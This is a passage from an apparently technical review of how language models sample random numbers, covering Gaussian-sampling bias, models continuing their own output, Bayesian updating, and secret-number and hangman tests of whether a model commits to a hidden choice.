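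The last control is to look at the whole distribution of first numbers. If the target were a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, a model that wrote 20 half the time and 40 half the time would match both figures but would be a very poor sampler. Zhao and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which can detect this. For every value, the test compares the share of the model's numbers at or below that value with the expected share. The result is the largest gap between the two. With 100 numbers, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.14 less than 5% of the time. The model that only wrote 20 and 40 would have a gap of 0.34, and one that always wrote a minus sign when the mean was 0 would have a gap of about 0.5.

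Reading the probabilities directly, as Liu and colleagues did, is more precise than collecting one number per run. With Llama, two readings per prompt, one at the start and one after a minus sign, cover every whole number from -999 to 999. With Qwen, the researcher has to take a reading for each digit, including the probability that the number ends there. The researcher can then calculate the expected first number for each prompt, which removes the randomness of drawing it. Most of the remaining variation comes from differences between sets of 64 samples, so for a model that follows its samples closely, the standard error over 100 prompts would fall from about 1 to about 0.13. Li and colleagues ignored any reading in which valid answers received less than 30% of the probability. The same check here would catch prompts where the model was about to write something other than a number.

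## Giving the model its own numbers to continue

The second half of the Gaussian-sampling test checks whether a model starts better when it continues its own numbers than when it continues real samples. Yan and colleagues took the 64 first-generation numbers from each run, put them in the prompt in place of the real samples and asked the model to continue again, which produced the second-generation numbers. Their explanation is that the first generation starts badly because the samples in the prompt are foreign to the model. If so, its own numbers should be familiar, and the second generation should start closer to the target.

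The instructions stayed the same. They still described the numbers as samples from a distribution, with no indication that the model had written them.

### How much the first number improved

The table shows how far the average first number fell from the true mean, μ, in each generation. Standard errors are in brackets, and an asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

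| Mean (μ) | Llama, first generation | Llama, second generation | Llama, change | Qwen, first generation | Qwen, second generation | Qwen, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | -6.30 (1.12)* | -0.76 (0.93) | +5.54* | -0.77 (0.49) | +0.50 (0.62) | +1.27 |
| 30 | -0.59 (0.96) | +3.68 (1.10)* | +4.27* | -2.90 (0.56)* | -1.02 (0.88) | +1.88 |
| 10 | -11.91 (1.04)* | -0.61 (1.16) | +11.30* | -1.49 (0.69)* | +0.21 (0.92) | +1.70 |
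| 0 | -9.63 (0.53)* | -2.71 (0.64)* | +6.92* | -4.35 (0.54)* | -3.24 (1.04)* | +1.11 |
| -10 | -4.53 (0.53)* | -4.28 (0.91)* | +0.25 | -4.26 (0.53)* | -3.04 (0.67)* | +1.22 |
| -30 | -1.84 (0.67)* | -4.29 (0.81)* | -2.45* | +0.48 (0.57) | +0.88 (0.95) | +0.40 |
| -50 | +2.33 (0.87)* | +0.16 (0.92) | -2.17 | -0.86 (0.52) | -0.37 (0.66) | +0.49 |

Yan and colleagues emphasize the number of significant misses, which fell from six of the seven means to four for Llama and from four to two for Qwen. The average size of the miss, ignoring direction, also fell, from 5.3 to 2.4 for Llama and from 2.2 to 1.3 for Qwen. With 100 runs per mean, even an unbiased model would miss by about 0.7 on average, so Qwen's second generation was not far from the best measurable result.

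Counting significant misses is a poor way to compare two generations, though, because two nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. The columns of changes give direct tests of the difference. Five of Llama's changes were significant, but at means of 30 and -30 the first number moved away from the correct value. At 30, it went from an almost perfect 29.41 to 33.68. After correcting for testing seven means, the change at 30 is still significant, but the one at -30 could be due to chance.

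Llama's improvement came entirely from the means of 50, 10 and 0. At the other four means, the average miss rose from 2.3 to 3.1.

None of Qwen's seven changes was significant by itself, but all were increases. A calculation that isn't in the paper gives an average increase of 1.15, about three times its standard error of 0.38, so Qwen's first number probably did rise. This mostly helped, because the number had been too low at six of the seven means.

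Qwen's standard errors also grew at every mean, from an average of 0.56 to 0.82, which made it harder for any change to reach significance. The larger errors mean that the first numbers became more varied, with a typical standard deviation of 8.2 instead of 5.6. Llama's typical standard deviation rose from 8.2 to 9.2. If the true standard deviation was 10, as seems likely, these changes are also improvements. However, the published figures can't rule out that the extra variety came from differences among the 100 lists that the model was continuing.

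### Which average the model should match

These misses are all measured from μ, but μ may be the wrong target in the second generation. The model no longer sees the real samples, so it can learn about μ only from the numbers it wrote. If Llama's lists at a mean of 30 averaged 33, then its 33.68 was a good continuation. Its 49.24 at a mean of 50 looks accurate, but it would be almost 4 too low if the lists averaged 53.

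The same problem hardly arises in the first generation, because the errors in 100 fresh sets of real samples nearly cancel. The same bias can affect every list a model writes, so the errors in those lists may not cancel.

The fair measure is therefore

second-generation bias = first number written − average of the 64 numbers shown,

worked out for each run and then averaged over the 100 runs. The biased number at the start of a first-generation list has little effect on this target, since a miss of 9.63 in one number out of 64 shifts the list's average by only 0.15. A small error that lasts through the whole list matters much more. Yan and colleagues found that most lists settled near μ, so the correction may be small. But they don't report the lists' averages, and even a shift of 2 or 3 would change the verdict at several means.

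### What ideal Bayesian updating predicts

An ideal Bayesian learner gains nothing from reading its own guesses. Suppose it starts with no preference about a coin and sees two heads and one tail. By the standard rule, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, it gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the next flip. If it now makes up a flip using that probability and adds it to the record, the estimate rises to 4/6 after a head and falls to 3/6 after a tail. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is

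3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5.

The estimate moves in any single run, but on average it stays where it was. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For a list of data and any number of places k,

P(next number is z | data) = P(number k places later is z | data).

The right-hand side averages over everything the learner might write in between. The rule applies when the order of the data carries no information, as with independent draws.

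Falck and colleagues tested the property in six models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed a model 20, 50 or 100 observations, then had it generate either half or twice as many new ones. They repeated each setting 200 times, reordering the observations each time. One of their measures was the average of the first half of the continuation minus the average of the second half. This difference should be close to zero for an ideal learner, and they simulated such a learner to find how large a difference chance would produce.

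Short continuations of coin flips mostly passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models failed more often when they wrote twice as many flips as they had seen. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B wrote ten times as many, their lists drifted steadily toward heads, although nothing in the data had changed.

Gaussian data were harder for the models to continue. The prompt stated that the numbers were independent draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. When the true mean was -1 and the models added 50 numbers to 100 real ones, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Results were similar for a mean of 1, but at a mean of 0 the models often passed the test when the continuations were short. GPT-3.5 had a different fault. Its numbers had a variance of only 0.71, whereas an ideal learner's should be slightly above 1 because its uncertainty about the mean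 adds to the spread of the draws.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They call the drift an "introspective hallucination" because a model's predictions change when it receives no new data except its own output. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models with instruction training, generally did worst. Both models in the Gaussian-sampling test have also had instruction training.

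These results are consistent with Yan and colleagues' claim that a model's own text changes its predictions systematically, which would violate the martingale property. They don't support the further claim that the change is an improvement, because in the longest coin-flip runs the models' own flips moved their predictions away from the data.

### How a bias should grow when the real data are gone

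The second generation also departs from the martingale setup by removing the real samples. An ideal learner should do worse as a result, because its prior already influenced the numbers it wrote, and it applies the prior again when it reads them as fresh evidence. A learner that knew where the numbers came from could correct for this, but the prompt presents them as samples from the distribution.

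Suppose the learner believes beforehand that the mean is somewhere around -30, with a standard deviation of 10 for that belief, and that the numbers themselves also have a standard deviation of 10. The belief then counts for as much as one sample. After 64 real samples that average 50, the expected value of the next number is

(1 × -30 + 64 × 50) / 65 ≈ 48.8.

By the martingale property, all 64 numbers in the learner's continuation have the same expected value, 48.8. When those replace the real samples, the next expected value is

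(1 × -30 + 64 × 48.8) / 65 ≈ 47.6.

With each further generation, the expected number moves 1/65 of the remaining distance toward -30. It is about 38.5 after ten generations, 10 after 45, and -13 after 100.

Psychologists call this kind of chain iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish used it to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). Each learner hears some sentences, infers the language behind them and produces new sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner has the same prior and picks a language at random according to its updated beliefs, the languages in the chain eventually depend only on that prior. Neither the starting language nor the amount each learner hears affects this outcome, although hearing more slows the change. If learners always pick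 the most probable language instead, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between generations.

Language models can make decisions randomly or deterministically. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses an iterated-learning task to work out which of the two a model does.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used such chains to draw out GPT-4's prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, they showed the model the results of ten coin flips and asked it to estimate the chance of heads. A program then drew ten new flips at the estimated rate for the next round. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds, starting from rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Most estimates ended up near 0 or 1, much as they do in chains of people. In similar chains about other quantities, such as men's lifespans and film earnings, the estimates settled within 11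 rounds.

Zhu also co-wrote the planning study, in which a second round is supposed to suppress the prior, whereas repeated rounds bring it out in the GPT-4 chains. The two papers don't contradict each other, because a program drew the new data in the GPT-4 chains and the model never continued a list of its own. Ten flips also carry far less information than 64 numbers, so the prior shows much sooner.

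The published averages show no sign that the prior compounds. Compounding would affect the slope of the best straight line through a model's seven first numbers, plotted against μ. An ideal learner's slope should be just under 1, because the prior pulls distant means inward, and it should fall further in the second generation, from 0.985 to 0.970 with the prior above. Llama's slope rose from 0.93 to 1.03, and Qwen's rose from 0.99 to 1.00. The main change was in the height of the line, which went from 4.6 too low to 1.3 too low for Llama, and from 2.0 too low to 0.9 too low for Qwen.

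This supports Yan and colleagues to the extent that an ideal learner would have done worse in the second generation, where their models did better. But it is harder for them to explain why the first number followed μ almost one for one in both generations of Qwen and in the second generation of Llama. A simple prior centered on one value would have weakened that link, so what the second generation removed looks more like a fault that lowers most first numbers than a pull toward expected values.

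### Does a model read its own numbers differently?

Yan and colleagues can avoid the compounding problem because they don't assume that a model gives its own numbers and real samples equal weight. On their account, a model's predictions are less uncertain when it continues its own text, so 64 of its own numbers should outweigh the prior more easily than 64 real samples do. In the arithmetic above, each of the model's own numbers would count as more than one sample.

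The size of this effect would have to vary a lot with the mean. The single-center prior that best fits Llama's first-generation results near zero is as strong as about 27 samples. If the first-generation lists averaged μ, each of Llama's own numbers would have to count as about 28 real samples to explain the second-generation result at a mean of 10, about four at a mean of 0, and fewer than two at -10. A more complicated prior could account for this variation, but the paper gives no reason why a model should weight its own numbers so much more heavily at 10 than at -10.

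It is also unclear what counts as "own text" here, because the 64 real samples came from a random-number generator, not a person, and both generations included the human-written instructions. If human wording causes the uncertainty, some uncertainty should remain in the second generation. A list of integers also contains much less of a writer's style than a paragraph does, so evidence that models recognize their own prose may not apply to it.

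A more ordinary explanation is that the model's lists differ from real samples in ways that make them easier to continue. If the first-generation lists had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, even an ideal learner would be less biased, because tightly bunched numbers are stronger evidence about their mean. With the prior fitted to Llama, the expected miss at a mean of 10 would shrink from 12 to about 4. The share of negative numbers in the list would also fall from about 15% to 2%, leaving far fewer of them to prompt an unwanted minus sign.

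GPT-3.5 produced narrow lists in Falck and colleagues' experiment, so such narrowing can happen. But Qwen's first numbers were more spread out in the second generation than in the first, which would be surprising if it had been continuing very narrow lists. Anyone with the original outputs could check the spread directly.

To separate authorship from these other differences, a researcher can vary the numbers in the prompt and leave everything else alone:

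| Numbers shown to the model | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Fresh Gaussian samples with the average and spread of the model's own list | Whether matching those two figures is enough |
| The model's own list in shuffled order | Whether the order matters |
| A list written by another model | Whether the author matters |
| The model's own list, unchanged | The original second generation |

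If matched Gaussian samples remove the bias as well as the model's own numbers do, the model's familiarity with its own text isn't needed to explain the improvement.

The list from another model is the most direct test of authorship. Llama and Qwen can each continue both their own lists and the other's. If Qwen's lists are simply easier, both models will do better with them. If models have an advantage with their own text, Llama should do relatively better with Llama's lists and Qwen with Qwen's. The researcher can add up the two advantages:

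own-text advantage = (Llama's miss on Qwen's lists − Llama's miss on its own) + (Qwen's miss on Llama's lists − Qwen's miss on its own).

Each miss should be the absolute distance from the average of the list shown. With 100 runs per combination, the standard error of this sum would be about 1.7, which is too large to detect a modest advantage. About 400 runs per combination would halve the standard error.

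Running more generations would also help. If a model's own numbers are easier for it to read faithfully, the third and tenth generations should stay close to the second, whereas a hidden pull would add up over the generations and become visible. Each of the 100 runs should continue as a separate chain, because averaging or selecting lists between generations would remove the errors the researcher is looking for.

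### When seeing earlier answers helps

Other experiments confirm that a model's earlier answers can correct a strong bias. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations and then 30 times in one conversation, where each model could see its previous answers. The wording never changed, so only the history could affect the result. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose each digit about 10% of the time in a single conversation.

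They define the B-score of an answer as

B-score = share in separate conversations − share in one conversation.

A large positive B-score means that the model gives an answer much less often once it can see its history. GPT-4o's share of favorite answers fell from 77% to 29% on the random-choice questions, and from 89% to 68% on questions that asked for its own preference. The average B-scores over the eight models were 0.41 for random-choice questions and 0.27 for preference questions. Vo and colleagues suggest that answers the model keeps giving in the longer conversation reflect a more settled preference.

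These models didn't need special confidence in their own text to do this. A model that has already answered 7 can pick another digit next time, much as models do within a single list. It would be worth testing whether a made-up history of 7s has the same effect, since the model could balance those 7s with other digits just as easily.

Gu and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that having a complete record of the earlier digits matters more than who wrote them. The model's new digits were reasonably even overall when the prompt included all its earlier digits, but when it included only the last one, the model tended to jump between low values (1 and 2) and 7. The model had produced the earlier digits in both cases, but only the full list contained enough information to determine which digits it had used too often.

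Even with the full history, the model failed to match bell curves. Balancing a list of digits only requires finding which ones have appeared least often, but matching a bell curve also requires working out how often each value should appear.

These histories also differ from the second-generation prompt in how they present the earlier numbers. Vo and colleagues, like Gu and colleagues, let the model treat them as its own choices, which it may try to balance, whereas Yan and colleagues presented them as samples to imitate. If a first-generation list is too low on average, a model that balances should write higher numbers, while one that imitates should stay low. A simple variation would tell the model that it wrote the list and ask it to keep sampling from the original distribution. Since this prompt would no longer contain any real samples, it should also state the intended mean.

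### When a model's own mistakes lead to more

In tasks with one correct answer per step, a model's earlier output can make its later answers less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers between -99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

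Accuracy at each turn also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly, even to a wrong total, so one uncorrected error could not explain the fall. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, and became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

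Sinha and colleagues call this the self-conditioning effect, a term they don't apply to every case of a model continuing its own text. They suggest that because models are trained to predict likely text, a history full of mistakes leads them to make more. Larger models did better in long conversations but were still affected by errors in the history. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, while asking them to check their work didn't fully solve it.

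The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the harm depended on what the history contained and how the conversation presented it, not on whether the model had written it. The same may be true of the benefit in the Gaussian test. Editing the history also suits that test, because a researcher can change a few numbers in a first-generation list and see how the next list changes.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that a model can depend completely on a number in its own history. Qwen3-8B processed a long series of records and numbered each answer. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when its history was unaltered. When Serval raised one number in that history by 10, around step 100, the model continued counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When each new message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps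 in all 20 runs.

In the first generation of the Gaussian test, the 64 real samples can serve as this kind of outside reference because they stay in the prompt while the model writes. If an early number is too low, the model can still compare its list with the samples. In the second generation, it can compare its list only with its own earlier output. An error in the average of the whole list should therefore pass from one generation to the next, even if the first number looks better.

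A model's own output helps when earlier choices show which options it has overused, or when an outside reference lets it detect a mistake. The output does harm when each step builds on the last and the model has no other record to check against. Both effects occur in random sampling, because a model can offset a single low number with a higher one but can't detect that an entire list is too low once the real samples are gone.

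### The opposite worry about a model's own text

Yan and colleagues assume that a model's own text is more familiar to it than human writing. Older research starts from the opposite assumption. In basic training, a language model always predicts the next token of text that people wrote. When it generates, it has to continue from tokens it chose itself, including mistakes of a kind that may never have appeared in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On this view, the model should do worse as its own text accumulates.

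The evidence on exposure bias is divided. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that exposure bias causes errors to accumulate and lowers the quality of generated text. The paper also showed that perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture this accumulation.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the effect by switching the opening text, much as the Gaussian test does. They had models continue either real text or text the models had generated, and compared the continuations using automatic measures and human judges. If exposure bias were a serious problem, the continuations of real text should have been much better. They were better, but the advantage was limited and didn't seem to grow as the models wrote more.

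Neither result supports the idea that models do better with their own text. However, both studies are older than Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and concern ordinary writing, and later training may have changed how well models continue their own text. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015, because it lets a model train on its own output and learn to correct its mistakes.

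The two views can also both be right, because Yan and colleagues' premise is about uncertainty and exposure bias is about errors. A model stuck in a loop is almost certain of its next token, but that doesn't make its text better. A repeat of the Gaussian test should therefore record the entropy of the model's predictions for the first number as well as its miss. If both are lower after the model's own list than after another model's list with the same average and spread, that would be good evidence for Yan and colleagues' account. If only the entropy is lower, the model is more certain but no more accurate.

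## Testing whether a random choice is fixed before it is written

A model that continues a list of numbers can read the earlier ones in the text. In a secret-number test, the researcher asks the model to pick a number without writing it, so the model can't read its choice in the text. The researcher then checks whether the model's later answers fit one particular number. If they do, the model may have committed to that number before writing it.

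### The secret-number test

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. Next came a fixed reply in which the model confirms that it has thought of one. The researchers then asked a single question, whether the number was i. They did this 200 times for each number i, each time in a separate conversation.

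Suppose a player picks a number x before hearing the question, sticks to it and answers honestly. The player says "yes" to i only when x is i, so the two events have the same probability. Since x must be one of the ten numbers,

P(yes to 1) + ... + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + ... + P(x = 10) = 1.

The probabilities add up to 1 even if the player favors some numbers. If a player picks 7 in six games out of ten, 7 has a probability of 0.6 and the other nine numbers have a combined probability of 0.4.

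Eleven of the 17 models scored below 0.05, and seven of those never said "yes" in 2,000 runs. (The paper gives o1-mini a score of -0.005, which must be an error, since a sum of rates can't be negative.) The other six were more varied:

| Model | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
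| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

The two models that Yan and colleagues used ended up far apart, with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.

Huang and colleagues suggest that most of the models may favor "no" because they judge how likely a guess is to be right, and a guess at one number in ten is usually wrong. But a model that gave "yes" the correct 10% chance for each number would score 1, so the models near zero also leaned too far toward "no". The rule also assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could in principle hold a number and still answer "no" out of habit when asked about it, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the model had no number.

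### Why a sum of 1 is not enough

A model can pass the test without having a secret number. If it answers "yes" a tenth of the time for each of the ten numbers, the rates add up to 1.

GPT-4o's score seems to be a coincidence of this kind, because it changed a lot with the range. For numbers from 1 to 3, the sum was 2.18, so the model said "yes" to each number 73% of the time on average. The sum was 2.03 for 1 to 9 and only 0.08 for 1 to 20. When the choice was between 1 and 2, GPT-4o said "no" to both every time.

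Its answers for 1 to 10 are also revealing one by one. The table shows how often it said "yes" at two temperatures.

| Number asked about | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 20% | 8.5% |
| 7 | 60.5% | 89.5% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0% |

Other researchers also found a preference for 7 when they asked models directly for a random number. In larger ranges, GPT-4o favored other numbers ending in 7, such as 17 and 37.

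The model looks almost committed to 7 at the lower temperature because of the decoding setting. Temperature affects only the final draw of each token, and the text before the question was the same in both columns, so the model's state when it reached the question was also the same.

It is more informative to ask about all ten numbers from the same point in one game, with each question in its own copy of the conversation. A player committed to one number says "yes" exactly once. With GPT-4o's rates at temperature 1, a set of ten answers would contain exactly one "yes" about 49% of the time, none 24%, and two or more 27%.

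### Contradictions in longer games

Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The objects came from a list with known rankings for volume, length, weight, density and hardness. A game ended when no object on the list fitted all the answers so far. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and finished none of its 200 games. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games.

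The researchers' own controls weaken their explanation that the contradictions come from having no secret object in mind. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games. Adding the correct rankings only reduced this to 72.5%. Even a 0.5% chance of a slip at each question would leave just 29% of 250-question games free of errors. We therefore can't tell from the contradictions how much of the problem came from having no object in mind.

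A number trick from the same paper has the opposite weakness. The model is told to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to copy, move and discard them until one remains, which should match a number it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model (Llama 3.1 405B) got a match in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got a match in all 150 trials. But the trick works for any four starting numbers, so DeepSeek-R1 could have made them up at the end, and its success is not evidence that it chose them early.

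Hangman avoids both problems. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models host the game by choosing a secret word while a program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was one particular word, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the clues. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and had not given the word away earlier. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model passed.

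| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Also its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Also a short private notebook | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Four existing memory systems didn't help because they stored what had happened in the conversation, where the secret had never appeared. Results were less clear when the secret was a medical condition and the questions were about symptoms. Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of those games with the visible conversation and 16% with its private reasoning, partly because it tended to reveal the condition.

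Commercial chatbots had the same trouble when Baldelli and colleagues tested them in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's private reasoning showed it choosing the word "galaxy". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the new reasoning gave the word as "jungle", and Gemini answered no. ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered as if they had chosen a word. When challenged, all three said they had no stored word.

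### Where differing answers come from

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) traces the failures to a common cause. A model's state depends only on the text it has processed, so two runs with the same instruction to choose secretly and the same reply, "DONE", have the same state. If one run later outputs a 3 and the other a 7, the difference must have arisen when the software drew that token, so neither run had its own secret number before then.

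Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. The argument also applies to Huang and colleagues' test, where every run had the same text up to the question. No run could have its own number, so the model could only have committed to one number shared by all the runs. An honest model that had done this would say "yes" to that number every time and never to any other, but GPT-4o did not.

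Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, had made the same point with a game of rock, paper, scissors. They write it in terms of entropy:

H(answer | text) − H(answer | text, state) = 0.

Someone who already knows the text learns nothing more about the answer from the model's internal state. A further argument is that training discourages a hidden choice. In the training text, people who announce that they have picked go on to reveal rock, paper or scissors, so the best prediction of the next word spreads probability over all three.

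Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes the model's answer repeatable, but it doesn't make the model commit to a choice before answering. A choice made earlier should not change when the question is reworded, but Jahrens and Martinetz point out that changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" could change the answer even with the same seed.

Shkolnikov tested the argument on two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly. When asked later, the models spread their answers over the ten options. They kept to a secret choice reliably when it was already in the text. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the software drew a choice from the model's own probabilities and added it to the text, the model stuck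 to it about 99% of the time.

This result changes how we can interpret an earlier experiment. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns, even at a temperature of 0. Luo and colleagues interpreted this as drift in the model's hidden goal. But each turn adds text, which changes the model's state, so its answer can change even if it never made a choice. In Shkolnikov's versions of the game, similar drift appeared when nobody had supplied a choice and almost disappeared when the text contained one.

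### What a model could still fix in advance

The argument rules out a difference in the model's state between runs that share the same text. That state could still favor one number, as GPT-4o's seems to favor 7. A probe could detect this bias before the model writes anything, but the number would still depend on the random draw.

The prompt could also settle the choice completely. Baldelli and colleagues prove that a model which sees only the visible conversation cannot both keep its word secret and answer consistently. Suppose the clues so far fit both "planet" and "magnet", and the player asks about the letter P. The same text produces the same reply probabilities whichever word is the secret, so the reply can't be right for both. The proof holds only if the secret can differ between games with the same text. A model that used "planet" in every game would answer consistently, and nobody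 could work out the word from one transcript. GPT-OSS 120B came close to this, choosing "planet" far more often than any other word.

Choices of this kind exist outside games. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool, such as a search engine. In some cases the probe predicted the decision correctly before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's hidden state toward the other decision changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. However, the prompt can determine whether the model uses a tool, without any random choice.

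In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for a model's final answer performed at chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and scored 0.857 one token before. Just before a word appears, the model's state has to contain what the model needs to write it, so a probe that succeeds at that point may have detected only the coming word, not an earlier decision. In a secret-number game, the researcher should therefore read the state well before the reveal and check that the same number explains the model's answers to different questions, such as whether the number is even or above 5.

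The remaining possibility is that a model writes "my number is 4" in reasoning that the user can't see. If the software keeps that reasoning, later answers can all refer to it. The commitment is then real, but it doesn't depend on a hidden state alone, because the secret is in text that the model reads. The high scores in the Hangman table came from this kind of storage. Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat interfaces discarded the reasoning between turns, which is how Gemini lost "galaxy".

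None of this rules out a plan in Yan and colleagues' height task. Their prompts ended in different starting heights, so the model began each list in a different state, and that state could contain particular later numbers.

### Tasks that need an early random choice

A model can safely put off each choice until the last moment when it writes a list of independent numbers, but doing so causes problems in other tasks. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces small tasks in which a good answer is random but its parts have to fit together.

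In one task, the model learns family links and must write two siblings followed by their parent. Suppose parent X has children a, b and c, and parent Y has d, e and f. Then "a, c, X" and "f, d, Y" are correct, while "a, d, X" is wrong. The natural method is to pick the parent first and then two of its children, even though the parent comes last in the text.

Ordinary next-token training does little to teach the model this method. Both children come before the parent in the text, so the model can predict the parent just by looking up the one they share. So it has to learn to predict the second child from the first, pair by pair. The standard version of the task had five parents with 500 children each, which makes 2,500 parent-child links but 5 × 500 × 499, or about 1.25 million, ordered pairs of siblings. The larger model's training set had 50,000 examples, which is plenty to show every link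 but covers at most 4% of the pairs.

To score a model, the researchers collected many separate answers and computed

score = number of different answers that are correct and new / number of answers,

where "new" means absent from the training data. Copying a training example earns nothing, and neither does writing the same new answer twice.

The researchers compared next-token training with a multi-token method, which hides the correct earlier tokens for part of the training and makes the model predict the whole answer at once. With those tokens hidden, the model can't look up the parent from the children. For Gemma 2B, the multi-token method raised the score almost fivefold on the sibling task and on a similar task about triangles in a network. The next-token models lost most of their points because they repeated training examples. Putting the parent first in the text also improved their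 scores, as the explanation predicts, but they still scored lower than the multi-token model. Among smaller models, a diffusion model, which fills in all the tokens together over many steps, scored up to five times as high as models trained on next-token prediction.

These results don't conflict with Shkolnikov's argument, because a model can plan around a random draw once the draw is in the text, but not before. In the example above, a model that writes one token at a time can make its random choice when it draws the first child. If it draws a, its state can then represent parent X before it writes anything else.

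### Random prefixes

Nagarajan and colleagues also found a way to supply the randomness before the first word. They put an unrelated string of ten random capital letters in front of every training example and gave the model new strings at test time. Even with greedy decoding, the model produced many different correct answers. It scored as well as it did with temperature sampling, and in some settings better. Without a prefix, Gemma scored close to zero because it kept giving the same answer.

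A random prefix gives each run its own text and therefore its own state, which the secret-number test does not do. Jahrens and Martinetz had similarly proposed putting a random value at the start of each conversation and training the model to make the same hidden choice whenever that value appears.

Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why meaningless letters work so well. They speculate that a prefix lets the model develop one idea from the start instead of keeping many possible. With greedy decoding, the prefix determines the answer whether or not the model settles on the whole answer early, so testing their idea would require other evidence. One test would be to train a model with prefixes on the secret-number game, then ask about each of the ten numbers in a separate copy of each conversation. If each prefix led to exactly one "yes", and to the same number when the model revealed its choice,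 the model would have a secret number in each run.

The method needs special training, and it didn't help the diffusion model or make summaries of news articles more varied. On two of the tasks, the small GPT-2 model improved only when the software sampled each token from the 50 most probable. The researchers also expect the advantage of multi-token training to shrink as the training set grows. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Aditi Raghunathan, who worked on the original study, repeats that study's conclusion about multi-token training but bases it on the same controlled tasks.

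More recently, *Moir* (2026) tested random input on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which did not have this training, by placing one random token before the text it generated. Without the random token, the most common first token accounted for over 52% of outputs. With it, a different first token was the most common, at 0.66%. This shows that a random prefix can vary how a text begins, but not that the model plans the rest of the text around it.

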